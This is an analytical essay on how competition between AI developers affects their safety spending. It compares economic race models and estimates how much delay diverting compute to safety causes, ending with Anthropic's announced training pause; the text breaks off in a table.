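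This disagreement does not affect how firms respond to a fixed safety bill. A larger lump sum x in Loury's model raises a firm's success rate, but a safety bill does not, so it works like the fixed cost F in Lee and Wilde's model. When a firm chooses how much to spend on research, it compares the gain from one more dollar with the cost of that dollar, and F is the same either way. A firm that pays a $1 billion safety bill and stays in the race should therefore spend exactly as much on research as before, in either model.

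The two models are less useful for estimating the cost of a delay. They are what Doraszelski calls memoryless, meaning that a firm's past research doesn't affect its chances now. Fudenberg and colleagues object that such a contest is not really a race, because no firm can ever pull ahead. If one of the two firms in Lee and Wilde's version of the example stopped for six weeks while its rival carried on as before, the rival would have about a 4% chance of finishing in the meantime. Otherwise the firm would resume level with its rival. The stop would cost it about $1.2 billion, net of the research spending it saved. This is far below the $19 billion in the earlier table, largely because an average wait of 40 months makes the finishing dates very uncertain, as a high σ would.

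### Firms that would rather wait than pay

Some firms find a fixed cost harder to bear than a delay, most clearly when they do not have the money. Lin (2022) notes that innovative firms, especially smaller and younger ones, often face financial constraints while competing in winner-takes-all races. A start-up with $600 million in the bank cannot pay for a $1 billion safeguard, even if it believes the safeguard would save it $19 billion in lost time. It can wait six weeks, although it must cover payroll and rent in the meantime and its chance of winning falls. Its spending is limited to the cash it has or can raise, and investors may not lend against a prize it will probably not win.

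Fixed costs also matter more to a firm that has not yet entered. In the Lee and Wilde example, a firm's expected profit before the entry cost is $33 billion with two firms in the race, $20 billion with three, $14.3 billion with four and $11.1 billion with five. If entry costs $14 billion, four firms can enter and each expects a small profit. If compulsory safety measures add $1 billion to the entry cost, the fourth firm stays out. The other three then spend $14.4 billion a year each on research instead of $16.5 billion, because they have fewer rivals. The added cost does not directly change any firm's research spending, but it slows the race by removing a competitor. Gilbert describes a more general result by the economist John Sutton. When entry requires very large sunk costs (those a firm cannot recover by leaving), firms can earn enough to cover them only if the market has few enough firms.

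Established developers may therefore have a motive to prefer safety rules that cost money over rules that cause delay. A rich company in a close race might support a requirement that costs every developer $1 billion, partly because some potential competitors could not afford it.

A developer far behind faces a similar decision about whether to stay in the race. If it is nine months behind and σ is three months, it has about a 0.13% chance of winning the $100 billion prize, so its expected winnings are about $130 million. A $1 billion safeguard costs more than seven times that, so a developer interested only in first place would leave the race before paying for it. The six-week delay costs about $110 million, which is much less than the safeguard but still most of the developer's expected winnings.

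## How models of AI races treat time and resources

The patent-race models don't include safety work, so they can't predict how much of it a competing developer will do. Later models of AI races add that choice, along with an assumption about what a developer gives up to work on safety. In some models the developer gives up speed, in others money or compute, and in one the safety work draws on a fixed stock of resources. This assumption largely determines whether competition makes the developers less safe.

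### Safety that costs only speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is

c − s

and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team receives 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely. Armstrong and colleagues call e enmity. When e is 1, a team regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

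*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) explains that safety lowers a team's score because meeting higher technical standards is costly and slows the team down. One can therefore read the score as time. If complete safety takes six months and differences in ability can put the teams at most three months apart, then μ is 0.5, and a lower μ would mean a closer race.

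Suppose first that no team knows its own capability or anyone else's. All of them then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more than losing, so the gain is εse/μ. But the team also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

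s = μ/(en)

If this is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 0.5, each team chooses a safety level of 0.25, and the chance of disaster is 75%. If complete safety took six weeks instead of six months, μ would be 2 and both teams would choose complete safety.

When every team knows every other team's capability, the outcome depends on the leader's advantage, Δ. The second team can overtake only by accepting a safety level below s − Δ, which is then all it can expect to receive. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − e)s. Overtaking therefore stops being worthwhile once the leader's safety level is no higher than

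s = Δ/e

At an enmity of 1, the leader spends exactly its lead time on safety. If it is three months ahead and complete safety takes six months, it does half the work and runs a 50% risk of disaster. At an enmity of 0.5, it does all six months of work, because the second team gains nothing by winning with half the safety. The gap in value between first and second place matters here, as it did in the six-week example. Bova and colleagues show that if the winner had to give half its prize to causes that every team valued as highly as its own success, the effective enmity would halve. The leader could then do twice as much safety work, up to the maximum.

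Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information about teams' capabilities makes the race more dangerous. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and μ at 2, their formulas give no risk of disaster if neither team knows any capabilities, 33% if each team knows only its own, and 42% if all capabilities are public. Knowing that a rival is close behind gives a team an additional reason to cut back on safety.

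*Racing to the Precipice* has no fixed costs, but one is easy to add. Suppose that complete safety costs a share k of the prize, that partial safety costs proportionately less, and that this spending doesn't affect a team's score. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, cutting safety then saves money but no longer helps a team to win. Raising the safety level s by ε is worth ε/n to a team and costs it kε, so every team chooses complete safety as long as k is below 1/n. With two teams, each would pay up to half the prize for complete safety. If complete safety instead took six months, and differences in ability could put one team at most three months ahead, both would accept a 75% chance of disaster.

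### A bill and a speed penalty in the same model

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) gives safe developers both kinds of cost, so the two can be compared directly. Two developers race through W rounds of work. A safe developer pays a cost c in every round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe developer pays nothing and moves at a speed s greater than 1 (s now stands for speed), so it finishes in W/s rounds. In each round the developers share a small market benefit b. The first to finish takes the prize B, and developers that tie split it. An unsafe developer loses everything with probability p. It may also be caught in any round and earn nothing for that round.

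Han and colleagues compare average payoffs per round. If the prize is very large, only the parts that contain B matter:

| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Safe developer | B/2W | 0 |
| Unsafe developer | (1 − p) × sB/W | (1 − p) × sB/2W |

Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones if B/2W exceeds (1 − p) × sB/2W, which simplifies to

p > 1 − 1/s

This condition shows which outcome is better for the developers as a group, but they may not reach it. In the model, developers tend to copy whatever behaviour pays better. Safe behaviour has the advantage if its payoffs against the two kinds of rival add up to more than those of unsafe behaviour. That requires B/2W to exceed (1 − p) × 3sB/2W, or

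p > 1 − 1/(3s)

Both conditions depend on the speed s, but not on the cost c. If unsafe developers are one and a half times as fast as safe ones, the two thresholds for the risk of a setback are 33% and 78%. When the risk is between these thresholds, unsafe behaviour spreads even though both developers would be better off if both were safe.

The cost of safety becomes negligible as the prize grows because it is a fixed sum, whereas a slower developer loses a share of the prize. How large the prize has to be depends on the total safety cost. In the paper's main numerical example, the cost per round (c) is 1, the short race lasts 100 rounds and the prize is 10,000, so the total cost is 1% of the prize. That is the same proportion as a $1 billion safeguard in a race for $100 billion.

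The next table removes one cost at a time to show how much each contributes. It uses the paper's full payoff formulas, including c and b, with its values for the market benefit (4), the speed of unsafe developers (1.5) and the chance of being caught (10%). Han and colleagues do not calculate these variants. Each figure is the risk of a setback above which safe behaviour has the advantage, so a lower figure means developers choose safety more readily.

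| What safe development costs | Short race (100 rounds) | Long race (1 million rounds) |
|---|---|---|
| Money and speed | 77.4% | 55.7% |
| Speed only | 76.5% | 7.6% |
| Money only | 1.5% | 41.7% |

In the short race, removing the fixed cost of safety makes almost no difference, while removing the speed penalty makes safety attractive at any risk above 1.5%. Even a fixed cost ten times as large, or 10% of the prize, would raise that threshold only to 19%. The model clearly supports the claim that delay discourages safety more than fixed costs do.

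In the long race, the fixed cost of safety is a heavier burden than the delay. The prize is so far off that earnings in each round matter more, and the fixed cost takes half of what each of two safe developers would otherwise earn. Han and colleagues conclude that the time-scale of a race has to be known before anyone can choose suitable rules for it. This also means that delay is the heavier burden only when developers care mostly about a prize at the end.

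However, the model probably exaggerates the harm from short delays, because the faster developer always wins, no matter how small its advantage. If safety adds six weeks to a 12-month project, s is 1.125 and the threshold is 70%, not far below the 78% for a developer that takes 18 months. The threshold falls sharply only when the speeds are exactly equal and the developers split the prize. In a real race, luck also matters. In the previous section's model, with a standard deviation of three months, a six-week delay cut the chance of winning from 50% to 31%, rather than to zero, for a developer otherwise level with its rival.

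Adding competitors makes safe behaviour harder to sustain in the short race, because a single unsafe developer can beat all the safe ones. Han and colleagues find that with many developers there may be no level of risk at which safe behaviour prevails without intervention.

### A fixed stock of resources

A fixed cost of safety can do more harm if it uses resources the developer needs for speed. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm has a limited stock of resources, R, and if it devotes x to speed, it has R − x left for safety. Speed raises the firm's chance of building AGI first, and safety lowers the chance that its AGI causes a catastrophe. In this model, every unit spent on safety slows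 the firm down, so even a fixed cost causes delay.

When the industry's resources are divided among more firms, the firms shift resources from safety to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Above a critical number of firms, the danger is so great that achieving AGI has negative expected value even for the winner, yet the firms keep racing.

In the model, firms race even when they expect winning to leave them worse off, because a catastrophe would also strike a firm that had dropped out. Suppose the prize is $100 billion, a catastrophe would cost each firm the equivalent of $300 billion, and AGI carries a 30% risk of catastrophe whoever builds it. The winner can expect 70% of $100 billion minus 30% of $300 billion, a loss of $20 billion. If a rival wins, the firm bears the same risk with no chance of the prize, an expected loss of $90 billion. Winning is therefore $70 billion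 better than losing. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists behind the model work, suggests that this may explain why some AI leaders call for regulation while investing billions in development.

Greater resources always bring AGI closer, but their effect on safety depends on the number of firms. Below a critical number, a richer firm builds a safer system because it can afford more safety along with more speed, but above that number, greater wealth makes catastrophe more likely. So a subsidy or a fall in chip prices could help when there are few firms and do harm when there are many. Dziuda told UChicago Harris that governments might therefore both limit the number of competitors and support those that remain.

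*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner takes nearly everything and a catastrophe would destroy everyone. Under those conditions, the size of the risk doesn't affect whether a developer waits or deploys. That conclusion seems too strong for most real decisions, since waiting can lower the risk if it gives others time to respond.

Models disagree about the effect of the number of competitors. In *Competitively Irresponsible* (Polborn 2025), two competitors are enough to create the danger, and additional ones make the players less reckless. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, which Polborn wrote with two other economists, more firms make things worse. The results differ because the two papers make different assumptions about the race.

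The assumption of a fixed stock of resources fits safety work that needs a developer's own chips and researchers much better than it fits paying an outside auditor.

### Compute at a market price

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, make almost the opposite assumption. Developers can buy as much compute as they like at a given price, and they divide it between performance and safety. Apart from constants, the two production functions are

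P = Xₚ^β

S = Xₛ^α × P^(−θ)

where Xₚ and Xₛ are the compute spent on performance and on safety, and P is performance. S is the odds against a developer causing a disaster, so a value of 4 means an 80% chance of avoiding one. The exponents α and β measure how fast each kind of work improves with compute. The exponent θ measures how much harder a system is to make safe as its performance rises. Each developer's chance of winning is its own performance divided by the total performance of all developers.

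Buying compute for safety leaves performance unchanged in this model, so it costs money but doesn't weaken a developer's competitive position. Competition can still reduce safety by pushing performance up when θ is positive. Jensen and colleagues find that when the trade-off is weak or absent, developers stay very safe even if their capabilities are close. This result matches the money-only case in the short race above, although their model doesn't include time and gives the faster developer only a better chance of winning.

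They then ask whether dearer compute would make AI safer. When the developers are identical, it does so only if

θ > α/β

Suppose that a higher price makes every developer halve its spending on both safety and capability. Less spending on safety makes a disaster more likely, but less spending on capability makes one less likely, because less capable systems are easier to make safe. Together, these cuts multiply S, the odds of avoiding a disaster, by (1/2)^(α − θβ). Let α and β both be 0.5, and let the developer start with an 80% chance of avoiding a disaster. If θ is 1.5, the cuts raise that chance to about 83%. If θ is 0.5, they lower it to about 77%, and if θ is 1, it stays at 80%.

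Whether a tax on compute would help therefore depends on a number nobody has measured well. Jensen and colleagues cite plenty of evidence that performance follows a power law in compute, but note far less research on safety.

Cheaper compute for one developer can also either reduce or increase safety, depending on the size of the discount. A small discount may intensify the race and reduce safety. A very large one puts the developer so far ahead that its rivals can hardly compete, and it can then afford to spend heavily on safety. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that this result depends on the prize having a fixed size. If better performance were valuable in itself, even an unchallenged leader would have a reason to keep improving it. They checked that their main claims held by solving the model numerically for a range of values, but did not prove them.

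### The value of developing a little longer

In the models so far, each developer makes one permanent choice about safety or follows one rule throughout. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models how far two firms will push a dangerous technology before they stop. Each firm advances at the same speed until it decides to stop for good. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either firm is still developing, a disaster may wipe out both firms' profits, and the risk never falls as the technology advances. Once both have stopped, the risk ends but the profits continue.

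Consider a firm deciding whether to go on while its rival's technology stays where it is. Let π be its current annual profit and r the discount rate, so that stopping now is worth π/r. Let g be the rate at which further development raises its profit in proportion, and λ the rate at which disaster arrives. Differentiating the paper's payoff formula gives the value of developing a little longer, per unit of time:

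(π/r) × (g − λ)

A firm that gives up that extra time loses the same amount. The expression is positive as long as the proportional gain in profit, g, exceeds the risk of disaster, λ, so the firm keeps going until the two are equal.

Whether delay costs more in a close race depends on how a firm's profit responds to its rival. In the paper's leading example, the firms share a market according to their technology, so g is proportional to the share that the firm does not yet have. Suppose the whole market yields $20 billion a year, the discount rate is 10%, the risk of disaster is 1% a month, and g is 6% a month multiplied by the rival's share. A firm level with its rival is worth $100 billion and gains 3% from another month of development, or $2 billion after subtracting the risk. A firm with 90% of the market is worth $180 billion but gains only 0.6%, less than the risk, so it would lose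 about $0.7 billion by continuing. The leader therefore stops and the level firm continues, even though a close second would still keep about half the market.

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by contrast, Fudenberg and Koh use the profit function described earlier, which makes g the same whatever the rival's position. Closeness between rivals therefore increases the loss from delay in their other model but not in this one.

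In *Racing to Ruin*, competing firms develop the technology at least as far as a firm without a rival would. They stop no later than the point at which g, for a firm level with its rival, falls to λ. This upper limit depends on each firm seeing immediately when the other stops. If they find out too slowly, both may race until disaster strikes.

The model covers permanent stops but not pauses of a few weeks, and in it the technology does not become safer through the passage of time alone. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* addresses both limitations by letting a firm choose any speed down to zero while outside safety research advances.

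### An experiment with pairs of players

Only one of these lines of work has been tested in an experiment. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a two-person race based on the model by Han and colleagues. In every round, each player chose between safe development, which advanced them one step, and unsafe development, which advanced them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. A player who won or tied could suffer a setback. The risk grew with their share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

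The researchers had registered two main predictions in advance, and the results supported neither. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% did not choose the unsafe option significantly less often than those facing 60%, and a separate test of each player's attitude to risk did not predict their choices.

The result in the paper's title comes from an exploratory analysis that the researchers ran afterwards, covering 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs. The clearest effect was that players responded to their rival's last move. If the rival had just chosen the unsafe option, a player's odds of choosing it were about 1.8 times as high. A player who would otherwise have chosen it half the time would then choose it about 65% of the time.

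The evidence on falling behind is weaker. When both players had chosen safety in the previous round, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third, enough to move the probability from 50% to 57%. This estimate barely reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.048), and it falls short when the analysis leaves out players' first moves (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen the unsafe option against a safe rival, the coefficients instead imply that those who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose it again. Other experiments on contests do find that people often take more risks when they are unlikely to win, so the general idea is plausible, but the paper's title overstates the evidence from this experiment.

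The unsafe option was both faster and better paid, so the experiment also cannot show how much each advantage influenced players' choices. Every pair raced under the same competitive rules, and no comparison group played without a rival.

Applying the results to companies requires further caution. The players were individuals making quick decisions about a risk that fell only on themselves, whereas a developer decides over months, through managers, boards and safety staff, about risks that fall largely on other people. The players also knew their positions exactly, while an AI company has to guess how advanced its rivals' unreleased models are. Companies may well also tend to answer a rival's move in kind, since managers have obvious reasons to follow competitors, but the size of the effect in this game doesn't indicate how large it would be in companies.

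### Where the models agree

The models lead to different conclusions about competitors, risk and resources, mostly because they use different assumptions about what safety uses up and different rules for determining who gains.

| Model | What safety costs | Assumption behind the main result |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Speed | The highest score wins for certain |
| Han and colleagues | Money and speed | The faster developer always wins, and in a short race the prize dwarfs the bill |
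| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Part of a fixed stock | A firm cannot obtain more resources |
| Jensen and colleagues | Compute at a market price | Spending on safety does not reduce performance |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* | Profit from further development | The gain from progress depends on the rival's position |

In Jensen and colleagues' model, developers can pay for safety without losing ground to a rival. They stay very safe even in a close race, unless better performance makes a system much harder to make safe. In the money-only variant of Han and colleagues' short race, developers also choose safety at nearly any level of risk. In the original version of that model, and in the models of Armstrong and colleagues and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, safety always slows developers down, and competition makes them less safe. This pattern supports the claim that delay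 discourages safety more than expense does in a close race with a large prize.

The models' agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five independent studies would be, because most of the later papers build on or respond to the earliest one, and Gan calls competitive underinvestment in safety a familiar mechanism. None of the models measures what a safety practice costs a real company. They do narrow the disagreement to a factual question, which is whether developers can get more resources. A billion-dollar safeguard is cheap for developers in Jensen and colleagues' model, who can always buy more compute, but it slows down firms in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, which can never get more of any resource.

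## When spending on safety turns into delay

How soon a developer can replace what it spends on safety depends on whether it spends money, chips or researchers' time.

### Money, chips and researchers

Money is the easiest resource to obtain. Anthropic's share offering in November 2026 was the largest on record, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

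Chips take longer to get. Epoch AI estimated how long a developer waits for different amounts of computing power, at a time when OpenAI owned about $15 billion worth of compute.

| What the developer has to do | Investment | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
| Build a data centre | About $3 billion | 1–2 years |
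| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Build a new chip factory | About $300 billion | 4–5 years |

These figures are rough, and a determined company can beat them. xAI completed its Colossus data centre in 122 days, while Epoch AI considers one to two years typical.

A safety team that needs a thousand chips for a month can usually rent them within days, so a small evaluation need not take any compute from research. A safeguard that needs a tenth of a large developer's compute has to take it from other work, because nobody rents out that much at short notice. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argues in Big Technology Podcast's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* (2026) that there will never be enough compute to satisfy demand. He has an obvious interest in persuading investors of this, but if he is even roughly right, any chip a developer uses for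 safety would otherwise be used for something else.

Experienced researchers are also scarce. Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), an interview with OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, describes a lab of 500 people that faces constant recruiting raids and has to rank 300 internal projects. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a blog post by Scott Alexander, mentions job offers from Mark Zuckerberg of up to $1 billion for a single researcher. Such offers can move researchers between companies, but they do little within a few months to increase the number of experienced researchers in the industry.

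AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, can now do some of this work. According to *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in September 2026. An agent's workday may be worth much less than a person's, and agents run on the same scarce chips. A developer that replaces its reassigned researchers with agents therefore ends up short of compute instead of staff.

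### From a share of compute to a number of months

Suppose that the rate of progress varies with research compute to the power a. If a developer diverts a share x of that compute to safety, it multiplies its rate of progress by

(1 − x)^a

and work that would have taken T months takes T/(1 − x)^a.

When the exponent a is 1, losing 10% of the compute slows progress by 10%, and twelve months of progress take 13.3 months. When a is 0.5, the same progress takes about 12.65 months. An exponent below 1 means that compute has diminishing returns. One would expect this in a lab with 300 ranked projects, because the lab can cut the least promising ones first.

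The share x is a fraction of the company's research compute, not of its total compute. For example, a company might use half of its chips for research and move 10% of all its chips to safety. If those chips all come from research, x is 20%. If they all come from customer service, x is zero.

### Progress with a tenth of the compute

The best available estimate of *a* comes from a more drastic case, in which a company loses nine-tenths of its research compute. Simulations in 2026 used a modified version of the AI Futures Model, which forecasts how AI might come to automate AI research, and found that this loss slowed progress by a median factor of about six, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8.

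In these simulations, the company uses research compute for experiments, AI agents that do research, and training its frontier models, and it cuts all three by the same proportion. Its capability depends on effective compute, which is the raw compute it has put into training, with each unit weighted by the quality of the algorithms at the time. Cutting compute tenfold immediately slows the growth of effective compute tenfold. But the algorithms keep improving, so each remaining unit of compute achieves more, and the growth rate partly recovers.

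Two quantities determine how far it recovers. Let research effort vary with compute to the power α, and let the difficulty of improving the algorithms rise with their current quality to the power β. For a cut of any size, the long-run exponent works out as

a = (α + β)/(1 + β)

If further improvements never get harder to find, β is zero and a equals α. The faster they get harder, the closer a rises toward 1, because a developer with less compute needs better algorithms to reach the same capability and so has to solve harder problems. With α at 0.5 and β at 1, for example, a is 0.75, and a tenfold cut slows progress by a factor of 5.6.

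A sixfold slowdown from a tenfold cut implies that *a* is about 0.78, and the 80% interval gives values from 0.54 to 0.90. For a cut that comes two years before AI can fully automate coding, the median slowdown is closer to fivefold, which gives *a* = 0.70. Gan's model, in which halving compute slows research by about 30%, uses a value of roughly 0.5. The next table shows how long twelve months of progress would take with each of these values, if compute does not otherwise change.

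| Share of research compute diverted | a = 0.5 | a = 0.70 | a = 0.78 | a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.3 months | 12.4 months | 12.5 months | 12.6 months |
| 10% | 12.6 months | 12.9 months | 13.0 months | 13.3 months |
| 20% | 13.4 months | 14.0 months | 14.3 months | 15.0 months |
| 50% | 17.0 months | 19.5 months | 20.6 months | 24.0 months |

Diverting a tenth of research compute for a year therefore delays the developer by about a month. If research compute costs the developer $10 billion a year, the diverted part appears in the accounts as $1 billion, the same as the safeguard in the earlier model of a race for a $100 billion prize. But in that model, a one-month delay in a level race with a standard deviation of three months costs about $13 billion, or about 13 times as much as a $1 billion safeguard that causes no delay.

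If the developer buys replacement chips and they take half a year to arrive, it loses about two weeks instead of a month, which still costs a little over $6 billion. If it had ordered them half a year in advance, it might have lost no time, but it would then have been tempted to use the new chips for capability research too.

The table probably understates the delay from short diversions. In the simulated model, training at first slows in full proportion to the cut, as if a were 1, and recovers only as the algorithms improve. If they improve tenfold a year, training takes three to four months to get halfway through its recovery from a small cut. A developer that diverts chips for six weeks would see little of that recovery.

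The exponent of 0.78 is a rough figure for several reasons. It comes from a 90% cut, and nobody has tested whether it also applies to a 10% cut. The estimate of how much research effort depends on compute comes from a poll of AI researchers, not from measurement. Most of the interval's width reflects uncertainty about how fast algorithms are improving now. The model also probably understates the slowdown because it treats all training as one continuous run, whereas real developers sometimes start again from scratch, which takes much longer with fewer chips.

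### When compute keeps growing

The simulations hold compute constant after the cut, but real developers keep adding compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) examines how AI progress would change if that growth slowed. It measures progress by METR's time horizon, which is how long a task takes humans when an AI agent has a 50% chance of completing it. This horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

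In their model, the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. Algorithms improve through experiments, which also need compute, and they may get harder to improve over time. When compute grows steadily, the quality of the algorithms soon settles into a growth rate proportional to that of compute. Whitfill and colleagues then use the fact that both compute and the horizon have grown at constant rates to derive

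growth rate of the horizon = c × growth rate of compute

where c is a constant. If compute grows half as fast, so does the horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI agents would then reach 50% reliability on month-long tasks in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the old trend would suggest. They would reach 80% reliability on the same tasks seven years later than the old trend would suggest.

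These long delays come from slower growth over a long period. Reserving 10% of compute for safety every year would not delay a developer by years, because it would have less compute but the same rate of growth. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, the delay is the time compute takes to grow by a ninth. OpenAI's compute grew at nearly the same rate as its time horizon, which makes the delay about one month. At the slower rate of 2.2 times a year, which Epoch AI gives for OpenAI's stock of compute, the delay is about 1.6 months.

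In the simulations with constant compute, diverting 10% of it to safety also delayed the developer by about a month, but the developer loses another month every year. When compute keeps growing, the developer loses the month only once. Over several years, a permanent safety budget therefore delays a developer with growing compute much less than one would expect from the table, provided that the budget's share of compute stays the same. If the share rises every year, the compute left for research grows more slowly, and the delay accumulates.

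Whitfill and colleagues tested part of their theory on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family differ in size but use the same algorithms, and the theory predicts that plotting their horizon against training compute on logarithmic scales gives a straight line. The researchers fitted 30 data points with a single slope and a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark. This explained 91% of the variation, or 95% after adjusting for how efficiently developers had divided compute between model size and data. The largest models fell somewhat below the line, and the researchers do not consider the evidence decisive.

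The theory's most disputed assumption is that only compute limits the search for better algorithms. This rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms ever faster without needing more chips. If such a singularity began, the delay from a given diversion could be much larger or smaller than the formula implies. The assumption of steady growth also looks weaker than it did in 2025. If Anthropic's rate of progress roughly doubled within a year, as METR estimated, the theory can explain this only if the growth rate of compute also roughly doubled.

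### One or two per cent of training costs

Alexander estimated in Astral Codex Ten that the safety rules then under discussion in the United States would add 1–2% to the cost of training a model. He based this on two nonprofits that test models for dangerous abilities, METR and Apollo Research, whose budgets he put at $5 million and $15 million a year. He raised the figure to $25 million for a large company, which would pay higher salaries. The next major OpenAI model would probably cost at least $25 billion to train, so testing would be about a thousandth of the total. People who worked at AI companies told him that most of the cost would come from complexity, personnel and delay, and suggested 1% instead. He added perhaps another 1% for the next round of proposals, such as outside audits and chips that report their location.

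Delay is therefore nominally part of the estimate, but Alexander never gives it in weeks. He does equate a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of one to two years, and at that rate a 2% increase in training costs would shorten the lead by three to six days. He allows that he might be wrong by a factor of ten, but even a 10% increase would shorten the lead by only two weeks to a month. A six-week postponement would be equivalent to raising training costs by 14–30%.

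At Alexander's own exchange rate, at least, an estimate of 1–2% therefore cannot include a delay of several weeks. His sources may have counted the cost of salaries and idle machines during a delay, but not the effect of falling behind competitors. The estimate could still be right for the rules he had in mind, which mostly required companies to test their models, publish their safety policies and protect whistleblowers. A company can meet these requirements without waiting, and can do much of the work while it prepares a launch. But the estimate is of little use for judging rules that impose a waiting period.

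Alexander was also writing about the race with China, in which he assumed a lead of one to two years. A 10% increase implies a delay of two weeks to a month, and even that would matter between American companies a few months apart.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have moved

In August 2026 OpenAI said that its new safety monitoring added about 20% to its compute needs (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). Work that once needed 100 chips would need 120, so a developer with a fixed number of chips could do about 17% less of it. The resulting delay depends heavily on how much of the company's work the monitoring covers. If the overhead applied to all of OpenAI's research, twelve months of progress would take 13.6 to 13.8 months, using the estimates of 0.70 and 0.78 for a. If it applied only to work that used a quarter of the research compute, the same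 progress would take about 12.4 or 12.5 months.

Anthropic's transfer of more than 100 staff to safety projects is harder to convert into weeks of delay. In the main versions of both models, research labour counts for little or nothing, so the transfer would hardly slow the company. Job offers of $1 billion are hard to reconcile with that assumption. Even where chips are the main constraint, somebody has to choose which experiments to run on them, and poor choices waste chips.

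Whitfill and colleagues sketch a version of their model in which progress on algorithms depends on both compute and people. Suppose, for illustration, that people have a weight of 0.3 and compute 0.7. If a lab of 500, the size Core Memory gave for OpenAI's in December 2025, lost a hundred researchers, its work on algorithms would slow by 6 or 7%, or about three weeks over a year. The slowdown would be smaller in a larger lab.

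The calculation treats all researchers as interchangeable, but according to Mathur, those Anthropic transferred include some of its senior technical team leaders. Moving them probably delays research more than moving average researchers would. But Mathur also reports that Claude is speeding up one part of the security work, replacing outside software with Anthropic's own, so the company may need fewer people for the work or return them sooner.

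Anthropic warns investors in its share prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", according to Tech Trenches. Companies list almost every risk they can think of in a prospectus, so the warning doesn't show how large the slowdown would be.

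## How much a pause really sets a developer back

In November 2026 Anthropic postponed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks and promised to wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it to help build later ones. Forecasters who modelled both delays expect the first to set Anthropic back much less than the second, even though it is at least three times as long.

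A pause's nominal delay is its calendar length, and its effective delay is how much later a given capability arrives because of it. The two are equal only if the pause stops all the work that leads to the capability and the work then resumes at its old speed. A developer that postpones pre-training usually leaves much of that work running. Its researchers still look for better algorithms and its suppliers still deliver chips, so the training run goes faster once it starts. The effective delay can exceed the nominal delay if the developer has to wait again with every new model.

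### What Anthropic decided

Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the postponement, Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. According to WPXI, Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by January. Tech Trenches points out that the company's share prospectus, filed on October 26, already mentioned a delay of "more than a month".

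The 14-day wait applies to every model that "advances the frontier". During the wait, Anthropic will not use the model for research that aims to make future models more capable, but it may use it for alignment, security and other safety work. Anthropic decides which projects count as safety work.

Neither measure stops the company's research, and Amodei did not intend them to. He considers a full pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

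### A training run that starts six weeks late

Suppose a training run would take 90 days. The simulations of a tenfold cut in compute assume that algorithms now improve perhaps tenfold a year, or 30% in six weeks. A run that starts six weeks late with 30% better algorithms needs 69 days to produce an equally capable model, so it finishes 21 days late instead of 42. The developer will probably also have more chips by then. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) assumes that compute grows by about 180% a year. With both improvements, the run takes 61 days and finishes 13 days late.

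The saving is smaller if the developer could have added the new algorithms to the earlier run while it was running. But the developer can use the machines reserved for pre-training for experiments or reinforcement learning in the meantime.

The delay may then go on shrinking after training has resumed. The simulations treat training as one continuous process that adds to a model's effective compute, its training compute weighted by the quality of the algorithms. If this grows at a steady rate g, a pause of length d leaves the developer behind by

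−(1/g) × ln[1 − (1 − e^(−gd)) × e^(−gt)]

where t is the time since training resumed. With algorithms improving tenfold a year and compute growing by 180%, effective compute grows 28-fold a year and g is about 3.3. The formula then gives these figures for a six-week pause in all training.

| Time since training resumed | Effective delay |
|---|---|
| None | 42 days |
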